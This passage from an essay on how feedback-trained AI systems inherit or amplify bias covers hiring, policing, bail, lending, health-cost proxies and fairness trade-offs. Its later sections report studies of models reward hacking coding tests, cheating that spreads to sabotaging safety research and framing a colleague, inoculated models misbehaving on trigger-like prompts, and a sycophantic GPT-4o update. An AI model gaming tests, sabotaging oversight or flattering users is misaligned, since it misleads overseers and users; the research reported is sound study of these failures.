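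Newer and larger models sorted people more strongly. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku, and models that did better on BBQ, a standard test of overt bias, tended to do worse here. Part of the explanation may be that the weaker models ignored the feedback and so couldn't learn stereotypes from it. Haiku's index, for example, was slightly lower than random choice would produce. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued.

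In another test, the four groups were white, black, Hispanic and Asian people, and the jobs were ones that Americans associate with each group. GPT-4o strongly sorted the groups into different jobs, with an index of 1.52 when it answered directly, and this time its assignments were similar in every run. Forty rounds of feedback in which everyone did equally well did not remove its initial stereotypes. A stereotyped choice succeeded 90% of the time, so the model encountered few failures and gathered little evidence about the alternatives. This is the most direct evidence here on inherited prejudice, and it goes against Silver and Sutton's argument, at least for learning within one conversation.

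Because equal rewards may have given the models no reason to explore, Wu and colleagues also tried a version in which each group was best at one type of job, with success rates of 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They did no better after 80 rounds. But even a much better explorer would often have missed the differences, because a model that spread its 40 hires evenly would have tried each group only two or three times in each type of job, far too few to tell 90% from 85%.

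### Which remedies worked

Written reasoning reduced the sorting slightly in most models. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, had no reliable effect. Lower success rates reduced the sorting a lot in some models. When only 10% of hires succeeded, Llama 4 Maverick's index was 0.31 with written reasoning but still 1.23 without it. However, an employer can't lower applicants' success rates to make hiring fairer, and GPT-4o's choices became more stratified again when the researchers used realistic success rates for each job.

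Information about individuals was more useful. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. With the extra details, the models had other ways to explain why a placement had worked and relied less on ethnicity, especially when the details were relevant.

Telling the models to be fair, or reminding them of values such as equality, had mixed results. By far the most effective change was to the objective. Wu and colleagues told the models that the mayor would pay a bonus for variety, equal to

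$$\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where *n* is the number of people from the applicant's group whom the model had already hired for that type of job. A successful hire earned one point as before. The fifth hire from the same group would thus bring a bonus of 0.2, while a first hire from another group would bring a full point, as much as a success. Almost every model except Gemini then spread the groups more evenly than random choice would have done.

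Like the exploration bonuses that help models find rare answers, this bonus rewards choices the model has seldom made. It is also crude, and when Wu and colleagues secretly made each group suited to a different type of job, it lowered the success rate by penalising correct choices. The bonus shrinks as hires accumulate, but with only about ten vacancies for each type of job, it never became small enough for the evidence to outweigh it.

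RL that changes a model's parameters could create a similar bias, although Wu and colleagues didn't test this. If two groups succeed equally often, the basic policy-gradient update favors neither group on average. Chance can still shift the policy towards one group, and the update doesn't, on average, reverse that shift. The other group then gets fewer trials. Developers can reduce this risk by combining results from thousands of conversations, so that one unlucky hire matters less. But any bias that forms in the parameters will carry over into later conversations.

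### Police patrols, bail and loans

Institutions were learning from selective feedback long before language models were. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, analyses software that sends police to places where they have previously found crime, and compares it to an urn of coloured balls. Suppose that two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, and the urn starts with one ball for each, in different colours. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol that neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

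Each crime discovered in a neighbourhood makes the next patrol there more likely. If two neighbourhoods have equal crime, every possible split of patrols is equally likely in the long run, so there is a 50% chance that one neighbourhood ends up with at least three-quarters of them. If one has even slightly more crime, it eventually gets almost all the patrols. The software's records would then show a huge difference in crime between the neighbourhoods, even though the real difference is small.

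Ensign and colleagues showed that the software can learn the true rates if it gives less weight to crimes found in heavily patrolled places. For example, suppose police visit one neighbourhood on 80% of days and another on 20%, and find a crime on one visit in ten in both. Over 1,000 days they record 80 crimes in the first and 20 in the second. Dividing each count by the share of days with a patrol gives 100 for both. No weighting can help with a neighbourhood that the police never visit. Reports from residents, which don't require a patrol, also weaken the loop but don't remove it on their own.

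Bail records have the same gap. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. The court learns whether released defendants come back for trial, but nobody can know whether jailed defendants would have. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City using an algorithm that predicted which defendants would fail to return.

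They got round part of the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, who saw similar defendants because the courts assigned cases more or less at random. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, and had the algorithm pick which of them to jail until it had jailed as large a share as the strict judges. They knew what everyone in this exercise had done after release, and the algorithm's choices prevented more crime than the strict judges' did. (The researchers' main measure of "crime" was failure to appear in court.)

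A broader simulation suggested that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could do so while reducing racial disparities. A perfect imitator of the judges would have achieved none of this, so learning from outcomes looks much better than learning from human decisions, even when many outcomes are missing. But comparing judges can show only whom else to jail, so the benefits of releasing people whom every judge would have jailed remain an estimate.

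A lender sees who repays only among the people it accepts. In *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2021) proved that if such a lender updates its picture of borrowers using only applicants above its cutoff, it permanently overestimates borrowers' typical credit score. Lending to randomly chosen applicants below the cutoff eventually corrects the error, but some of them are very unlikely to repay.

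Yang and colleagues propose a compromise in which the lender occasionally accepts people below the cutoff, but only those within a certain distance of it. A bank with a cutoff of 650 might accept one in 20 applicants who score between 600 and 650 and nobody below 600. They prove that this can correct the lender's estimates under some assumptions about how scores are distributed. Rules requiring equal treatment of groups can speed up the correction for one group while slowing it down for another.

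### Interviewing people in order to learn about them

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) applied a similar idea to 88,666 real applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science at a large American company. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and about 90% of interviews led to no hire.

Li and colleagues compared the recruiters with two algorithms. One used ordinary supervised learning, which predicted each applicant's chance of getting the job from past results and chose the highest. The other added a bonus for uncertainty. In its general form, this kind of score is

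$$\text{score}(x) = \hat\mu(x) + \kappa\,\hat\sigma(x)$$

where *x* is the applicant's record, μ̂ is the predicted chance of being hired, σ̂ is the uncertainty in that prediction and κ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 20%. The company has interviewed hundreds of people like one of them, so the uncertainty is 2 points, but it has interviewed few like the other, so the uncertainty is 10. With κ at 1 they score 22% and 30%, and the less familiar applicant gets the interview. If similar people then do badly, the uncertainty shrinks and the algorithm stops choosing them.

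| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| Learning with an exploration bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Both algorithms chose much stronger candidates than the recruiters did, by the company's standard, but supervised learning cut the Black and Hispanic share of those chosen by more than half, while exploration raised it well above 13%. The exploring algorithm had no diversity target, and a version that wasn't given race, ethnicity or gender still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants for interviews than the recruiters had. The exploring algorithm also chose better candidates than supervised learning with quotas for each group.

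Exploration produced five fewer hires per 100 interviews than supervised learning, and the company would have to hope that what it learned made up for this later. When Li and colleagues artificially changed how good different applicants were over time in a simulation, the exploring algorithms learned about the changes more effectively, which offers some support for that hope.

The algorithms' hiring rates are estimates, because the company never tried either algorithm. Many of the applicants the algorithms chose had never been interviewed, so Li and colleagues inferred how they would have done from similar applicants who had. To check for hidden differences between these groups, they used the company's random assignment of applicants to strict or lenient recruiters. The applicants whom strict recruiters picked did no better than those whom lenient recruiters picked. The simulated algorithms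 could also learn only from people the recruiters had interviewed, so a live trial might turn out differently. Getting hired may also be a poor measure of ability, since prejudiced interviewers could reject good candidates.

The study is still the best evidence here that learning from results can reduce a social bias. But both algorithms had the same reward, the chance that an interview leads to a hire, and one of them made the company's interviews less diverse. The other made them more diverse because it also gave extra weight to learning about applicants it had little data on.

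### Who pays for exploration

An unsuccessful interview wastes a few hours, but most other experiments on people do more harm. A borrower who gets an exploratory loan and can't repay it may end up with debts and a worse credit record. If a court released defendants at random to see what they would do, some of them would commit crimes against people who had never agreed to take part.

Limiting exploration can keep its harms fairly small. In the earlier hiring example, the employer could correct a false belief about the rejected group by giving it 5% of jobs. Over 100 hires, the employer can expect no extra failures if both groups succeed 60% of the time, and one or two if the rejected group succeeds only 30% of the time. Never hiring from that group also harms people, but the harm is harder to see because good applicants who are never hired leave no record of what they could have done.

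Sometimes a system can learn without experimenting on anyone. The bail researchers used existing differences between judges, and an AI system could learn from similar variation among doctors or recruiters, but only about options that somebody has chosen. When doctors test a new treatment, they ask patients for consent and compare treatments only if they are unsure which is better. A health assistant that tried unusual advice on some users to see what happened would also be running a trial, but its users might not know it.

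The burdens of exploration may also fall unevenly. An exploration bonus makes a system more likely to select the people it has the least data on, who often belong to groups that institutions have neglected. This gives them more opportunities when the system allocates interviews, but subjects them to more experiments than anyone else when it decides who gets an untested drug or where to send the police.

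## Rewards that measure the wrong thing or record an unfair world

Exploration gives a system evidence about options it would otherwise ignore, but what it learns from that evidence depends on what the reward measures. A reward can mislead a system even if every measurement is correct. It may be only loosely connected to the goal, have a loophole that the system learns to exploit, or accurately record other people's discrimination. The evidence from health care and hiring is about social prejudice. The evidence on loopholes comes from programming and concerns models' behavior more than their beliefs.

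### Why optimising a proxy widens the gap

A proxy is a measure that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure, as exam results stand in for knowing Spanish. Let *W* be the true value of a plan, compared with an average plan, and let *R* = *W* + *E* be its score, where *E* is the measurement error. Among plans picked at random, the errors average out to zero. Among plans picked for their high scores they don't, because a plan can score well either by being good or by having a lucky error. If *W* and *E* are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the average true value of a plan that scores *r* is

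$$\mathbb{E}[W \mid R=r] \;=\; \frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_W^2+\sigma_E^2}\; r$$

where σ<sub>*W*</sub>² and σ<sub>*E*</sub>² are the variances of the true value and the error. If the variances are equal, half of any high score is error. A plan that scores 2 is overrated by 1 on average, and a plan that scores 6 is overrated by 3, so the gap widens as a system searches harder for high scores.

In this example the true value still rises, though only half as fast as the score. It can fall if a few plans fool the measure completely, like Byrnes's step counter strapped to a paint shaker. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 scores 10 but is worth no more than an average plan. With both variances equal to 1, picking the plan with the highest score gives these results on average:

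| Plans compared | Score of the chosen plan | Its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

A search through 100 plans usually misses the misleading ones, but a search through 10,000 almost always finds one. RL also searches for high scores, and longer training or a weaker KL penalty lets it search further. A system can therefore improve for a while and then get worse even as its reward keeps rising. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

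The errors in this example are random, so they favour no one in particular, but many real proxies are wrong about the same people in the same way every time.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one, with records from 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Patients in the top 3% of predicted costs qualified for the programme automatically, and the software prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

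The predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so someone checking only the algorithm's calibration would have found little wrong with it. Among patients with scores near the middle, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

But patients whose care cost the same were not equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At any score, Black patients therefore tended to be sicker, with higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other reasons for the lower spending, such as poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices.

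To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients near the cutoff were equally healthy. These replacements raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new algorithms that were identical except for the outcome they predicted. For each one, they looked at the patients in the top 3%:

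| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, and the algorithm still identified many of the most expensive patients. The company that made the original algorithm repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost target with a combination of health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

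Doctors had corrected very little of this with their own judgement. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The algorithm learned to predict medical costs and did not use RL, but those costs are a grounded signal in Silver and Sutton's sense because they record events rather than opinions. Data from more patients would have made its predictions more accurate but no fairer. The people who chose the target wrongly assumed that spending measures need, and researchers needed separate data on health to expose the mistake.

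Developers can check for such problems before training a system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses the same case to show that 1,024 patient records are enough to identify the least biased of several available targets. This works only if someone has recorded a better target than cost.

### Models that cheat on their tests

A verifiable reward can also be a poor proxy, because code can pass a set of tests without solving the problem. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often this is possible in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for fixes that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then checked whether each one behaved differently from the correct fix. The model succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude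 Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, so tests that are adequate for one model may be too weak for a more capable one.

Wrong fixes have also entered training data. Rajan checked 873 fixes that developers had used to train an open coding model because the fixes passed their tests. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong, and other combinations of AI reviews gave figures from 6.4% to 10.5%. One of the wrong fixes gave special treatment to the exact case the test checked. Another removed security checks from a login system. No person reviewed these verdicts, and the harm to training is uncertain. Rajan cites an experiment in which flawed tests changed a model's performance on new problems by only 0.20 points.

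Cheating that earns reward in one setting can spread to others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three small Qwen models on puzzles they could solve honestly or by cheating, then tested them on ordinary programming problems. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits. The models cheated differently than they had on the puzzles, which suggests they had learned a general tendency to cheat. RL strengthened this tendency in all three models.

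The largest models do this too. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models new programming problems in a setting where they could not access the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of solving the problem, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui believes models learn this shortcut from RL tasks that accidentally leak their answers.

That explanation is plausible, because RL reinforces common routes to reward more often than rare ones, and on a hard problem a leaked answer may be much easier to find than an honest solution. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence that a model has corrected anything it inherited from its training data, since it may have found a way to score well without changing its false beliefs.

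### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during RL also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research, according to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). Jose and Stastny reproduced the general effect with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave the model hints about how to cheat. Most of the later checks did not involve programming. In one, the model worked as a trading assistant and could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

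Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to. The hints make the experiment unlike ordinary training, but they don't explain why a model that cheats on programming tests would be more willing to frame a colleague.

Jose and Stastny think the reason is that the model already associated cheating with other bad conduct. They tried to remove this association by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. Yet after RL it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

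This result shows that an association from earlier training can affect what a model learns from its rewards, apparently even after the model has stopped expressing that association when asked. Experience may therefore not simply replace what a model learned from text.

### What reduced the cheating and its effects

The most direct remedy is to fix the tasks. When Jose and Stastny removed the loopholes, RL no longer made the model misbehave more. In a large training run, fixing the tasks takes continual work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks after training began, even though the tasks had been checked beforehand. Some tasks had leaked their answers, and others were impossible because files were missing. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a separate AI agent to search for exploits, and repeated the search after each round of repairs until the agent found none.

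Repairing flawed tests can introduce new errors. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the new tests that a language model wrote to block wrong fixes also rejected the correct fix. Running every new test on the correct fix solves this problem, and with that check Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, is meant to stop the effects of cheating from spreading, even if the model still cheats. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny's models still cheated, but on the other checks they behaved much like models that had never learned to cheat. Another group tried to reproduce this benefit and found none.

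Inoculation may also hide a problem instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models passed standard checks but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the new prompt meant the opposite. Mixing bad examples with good ones had a similar result. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the problem was smaller when models learned from their own answers, as they do in RL.

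*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a December report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That report and Gui's results from a month earlier could both be true if cheating has become rarer overall but persists on the hardest problems.

Programmers can also rerun a suspicious fix and compare it with a correct one, but a health assistant's developers never see how a patient would have fared with different advice.

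### Learning discrimination accurately

Suppose a chain of shops employs workers from two equally able groups, A and B. A willing customer buys 20% of the time from a worker in either group, but 30% of customers refuse to buy from anyone in group B. If *a* is a worker's ability and *d* is the share of customers who refuse to deal with that worker's group, the sales rate is

$$s = a\,(1-d)$$

If workers in group A make 20 sales per 100 customers and workers in group B make 14, a system rewarded for sales will correctly learn that group A sells more, and it will learn to prefer group A.

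More experience won't change this. Further hires would have corrected the false belief of the employer who gave up on a group after one bad hire, but here they would only confirm the difference. Rewarding accurate forecasts doesn't help either. A forecaster who, out of a sense of fairness, gave group B's workers a 20% chance of each sale would get a worse Brier score than one who said 14%.

Outcomes could still correct a false belief about *why* group B sells less. If the chain also sells through a website that hides workers' identities, both groups will make 20 sales per 100 customers there, which is good evidence that they are equally able. A system with a good causal model could work out both *a* and *d*. But if its reward is sales, it will keep assigning group A to the shops, because customers' refusals cost the chain money whatever their reason.

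No amount of sales data can settle whether the employer should rank workers by *a* or by *a*(1 − *d*). Ranking by sales makes the most money but passes the customers' prejudice on to the workers. Ranking by ability treats equally able workers equally, but the chain loses six sales for every 100 customers whom group B serves instead of group A. An employer who preferred to rank by ability could build that into the reward by dividing group B's sales by 0.7, but someone would have to make that choice and defend it, perhaps to shareholders who disagreed.

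In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Friedman and Nissenbaum call a system biased if it systematically disadvantages people on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. By this standard, a program that refuses credit to people who persistently fail to pay their bills is not biased, while one that marks people down for having ethnic surnames is. Group B's sales record is relevant to the company's profits, but it reflects the customers' behaviour as well as the workers' ability. The dispute is over whether that record is an appropriate ground for a decision.

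The disparity can also become self-fulfilling. If the system gives group B fewer shifts, its members get less practice and may eventually become less able. The system would then be right about their ability too, but partly because of its earlier decisions.

Many real measures are poor proxies that also record an unfair world. Obermeyer and colleagues cite supervisors' ratings, which prejudice can affect, and credit scores, which reflect unequal pay. Arrest records have a further problem because they depend on where the police patrol.

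### Why standards of fairness conflict

Adding a fairness rule to the reward would not let developers avoid these choices, because some reasonable fairness rules are incompatible with each other and developers would have to choose between them.

Suppose that an algorithm flags defendants who it predicts will miss their court date. There are 100 defendants in each of two groups, and more people in group B would miss court, perhaps because they live further away or can't get time off work:

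| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court | 20 | 50 |
| Flagged correctly | 16 | 40 |
| Flagged wrongly | 4 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of people who would miss court that the algorithm flags | 80% | 80% |
| Share of people who would attend that the algorithm flags | 5% | 20% |

Flagged defendants are equally likely to miss court in both groups, and the algorithm flags the same share of the people who would miss court in each. But a defendant who would have turned up is four times as likely to be flagged in group B as in the other group. If flagged defendants wait for trial in jail, the people wrongly flagged in group B have a strong complaint.

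Better programming can't remove the conflict. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), Chouldechova showed that these quantities are tied together. If *p* is the share of a group who would miss court, *v* is the share of flags that are correct and *c* is the share of absentees whom the algorithm catches, the share of reliable people it wrongly flags is

$$f = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot c$$

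If *v* and *c* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, *f* must differ too, unless every flag is correct or the algorithm catches nobody. To lower group B's rate of wrongful flags to 5% while keeping 80% of its flags correct, the algorithm would have to catch only 20% of the group's absentees instead of 80%. Someone who cares most about public safety and someone who cares most about wrongful detention could agree on every number in the table and still prefer different algorithms.

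In *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022) argue that such conflicts arise because people have had unequal chances in life. They use the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a society that opens its warrior class to anyone who can pass a test of skill. The test may measure fighting ability perfectly, but only children from warrior families have had the food and training to pass it. Under one view of fairness, it is enough that the best fighter wins, while under another, everyone must also have had a fair chance to become a good fighter. The results of the contest can't show which view is right.

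Hiding information from the system also often fails. The health-care algorithm was biased even though it was not given patients' race. Arif Khan and colleagues describe an American campaign to stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Without that information, employers judged applicants by their group, which harmed people with clean records from groups that employers associated with crime.

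Even a reward for equal treatment can miss part of the problem. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 résumés that were identical except for the name. On average the models were more likely to hire women than men, but most of them recommended lower pay for women. A developer who checked only hiring decisions would have concluded that any bias favoured women.

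### Better selection, fewer older workers

In Bone and colleagues' hiring experiment, ten language models chose between pairs of applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The results show that post-training can improve selection while making it less fair. On average, measures of how well the applicants matched the job explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before post-training and 16.5% after. Race, gender and age together explained only 1.5% before and 1.6% after, but most of the models became less likely to choose older applicants. In Olmo 3, the supervised fine-tuning stage that increased the age bias also produced the largest improvement in selection.

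Bone and colleagues measured qualifications by how closely an applicant's job titles, degree and skills resembled the wording of the vacancy. A model could score higher on this proxy by matching words more closely, without getting better at finding people who would do the job well.

The models also agreed with one another more after post-training. An applicant whom one employer rejects unfairly can usually try another, but that helps little if every employer's software makes the same mistake. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other person. If each model chose independently at random, about 1% of applicants would be excluded, and if the models always agreed, about half would be. The actual figure was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% afterwards.

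Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. But after post-training, the rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Across all combinations of race, gender and age, it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

These results aren't evidence about learning from real hiring outcomes, because the models had the general post-training that companies use to make chatbots helpful and received no feedback on whether the people they chose did well at work. The study therefore can't show whether the lower callback rate for older applicants reflects a false belief about their ability or a pattern in how real employers behave.

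Training on outcomes might help separate these explanations, depending on which outcome the developers used. If they rewarded models for predicting which applicants employers call back, the models would learn any prejudice those employers have against older people. Measuring how well people work would be a better test of beliefs about ability, as long as the managers judging that work didn't share the prejudice.

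## Feedback that comes from people's approval

Much of the feedback available to AI systems in use consists of individual people's reactions, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, clicks, purchases and votes for candidates. These reactions are plentiful and easy to collect, and they come from people who have seen what the system did. But they reflect the same beliefs and tastes that people put into the system's training text. The evidence here is mostly about false statements and overconfidence, with some about values and almost none about social prejudice.

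### Tasting a cake and believing an answer

Silver and Sutton distinguish an expert who judges a recipe from a person who has eaten the cake. They suggest that an assistant could similarly improve the medication it recommends by learning from users' reports of how much their headaches hurt.

A person with a headache is the best judge of how much it hurts, and can report that a remedy worked even if they expected it to fail. A reward based on such reports could teach an assistant that a remedy helps even though most doctors dismiss it.

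Even so, the report covers only the pain at that moment. People often feel better after taking a placebo, so an assistant could raise its reward by exaggerating how well a pill works. Taking painkillers on most days can also cause more headaches, and a rating given an hour after each pill would not capture this.

The distinction breaks down when the product is a belief. Suppose a user who has just bought a "detox" tea asks whether it cleans the liver. The assistant says it does, and the pleased user gives a thumbs-up. The user has read the answer but hasn't experienced any effect on the liver. So although the thumbs-up resembles tasting the cake, in that the user is reacting to something they have received, it is a prejudgement about whether the tea works, just like the expert's verdict on the recipe.

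A little arithmetic shows when approval favours the truth. Suppose that users approve of an unwelcome truth 60% of the time. They approve of a pleasing falsehood 90% of the time if they don't notice that it is false, and never if they do. If *d* is the chance that they notice, the falsehood earns more approval whenever

$$0.9\,(1-d) > 0.6, \qquad \text{that is, whenever } d < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The true answer scores higher than the false one only if more than a third of users recognize the falsehood before they rate it. Collecting more ratings doesn't change that threshold.

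Whether a person's reaction counts as real-world feedback depends on what they have found out by the time they react. A thumbs-up is good evidence that someone liked an answer, so it can correct a system's false beliefs about what people like. But it can correct the system's false beliefs about livers, for example, only if users learn something about their own livers before they rate the answer.

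### A judge that learned from the same text

The reward models used in place of human raters usually start as language models, so they have been trained on a vast amount of human text before they are trained on any ratings.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this starting point affects the scores. They asked ten leading reward models, some built from Google's Gemma and others from Meta's Llama, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For each model, they recorded the score it gave to every word and word fragment in its vocabulary. In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same human preferences.

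Half of the 54 questions asked about something good, such as the greatest thing ever, and the other half about something bad, such as the worst. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed. The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, and the difference was already present after pretraining.

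Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Experiments with different amounts of data suggested that reducing the gap substantially takes at least 100,000 preferences. Yet a pair of reward models from another research group still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000.

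That last comparison may be misleading because the other group used a regulariser, an extra training term that preserves the original model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its values too. But Christian and colleagues found that reward models built from Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from those built from Llama and Gemma after training on 100,000 preferences.

The study relies on one-word answers, and its training experiments cover only two kinds of value. Ranking freedom above love is neither a false belief nor a prejudice, and nobody can say which ranking is correct. The finding still matters for inherited bias because errors in the text could pass through the reward model into the reward in the same way.

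An error that entered the reward model this way would affect training twice, through the starting model and through the reward. In the earlier KL penalty example, with β at 0.1, a reward one point higher for the truth was enough to overcome the starting model's 1,000-to-1 odds in favor of a popular error. Now suppose the error also raises the reward for the false answer, so that the truth's advantage shrinks to half a point. The reward then multiplies the odds for the truth by only about 150, and the model still favors the error by nearly 7 to 1.

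### Which faults in the judge yield to correction

Reward models can also exaggerate slight tendencies in people's ratings. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more like a list or fuller of jargon, while changing as little else as possible. They then compared reward models' choices between the original and rewritten answers with the majority vote of three people.

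The reward models disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of the cases involving jargon or vagueness. In their training data, people had shown only a mild preference for jargon, choosing the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none.

The pattern was different for flattery. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Commercial chatbots acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

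*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that even leading reward models favour confident answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy in picking them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge. A chatbot trained on these models' scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right, whereas the Brier score penalises confidence in wrong answers.

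An older reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, too often chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove such faults without retraining. They recorded a reward model's internal activity, a list of numbers **h**, for answers with and without an unwanted feature. The difference between the two averages gives a direction **p**, scaled to length 1, and the correction subtracts the activity that lies along it:

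$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

When α is 1, the correction completely removes that part of the activity. The method reduced the length and confidence biases. Applying several corrections together lowered the average score on a general test of reward models by less than a point.

The correction didn't work for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model got right on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. The correction couldn't reduce this without causing other problems, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Agreement is a fault only when the user is mistaken, so a correction that ignores the facts will struggle to separate good agreement from bad.

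Bharadwaj and colleagues instead retrained reward models on extra examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. The table puts the two sets of results together:

| Fault | Change in disagreement with people after retraining | Result of subtracting a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points | Not tested |
| Jargon | −17.1 points | Not tested |
| Length | −3.4 points | Reduced the fault |
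| Overconfidence | Not tested | Reduced the fault |
| Flattery or agreement | +3.8 points | No improvement without a cost |
| Lists | +4.7 points | Not tested |

The increase for flattery is less of a failure than it looks, because retraining made the reward models choose flattering answers less often. They had already chosen them less often than people did, so the change moved them further from the human votes, which lowers their score if the standard is what people like.

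### The flattering version of ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The new version reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025 and was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

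OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

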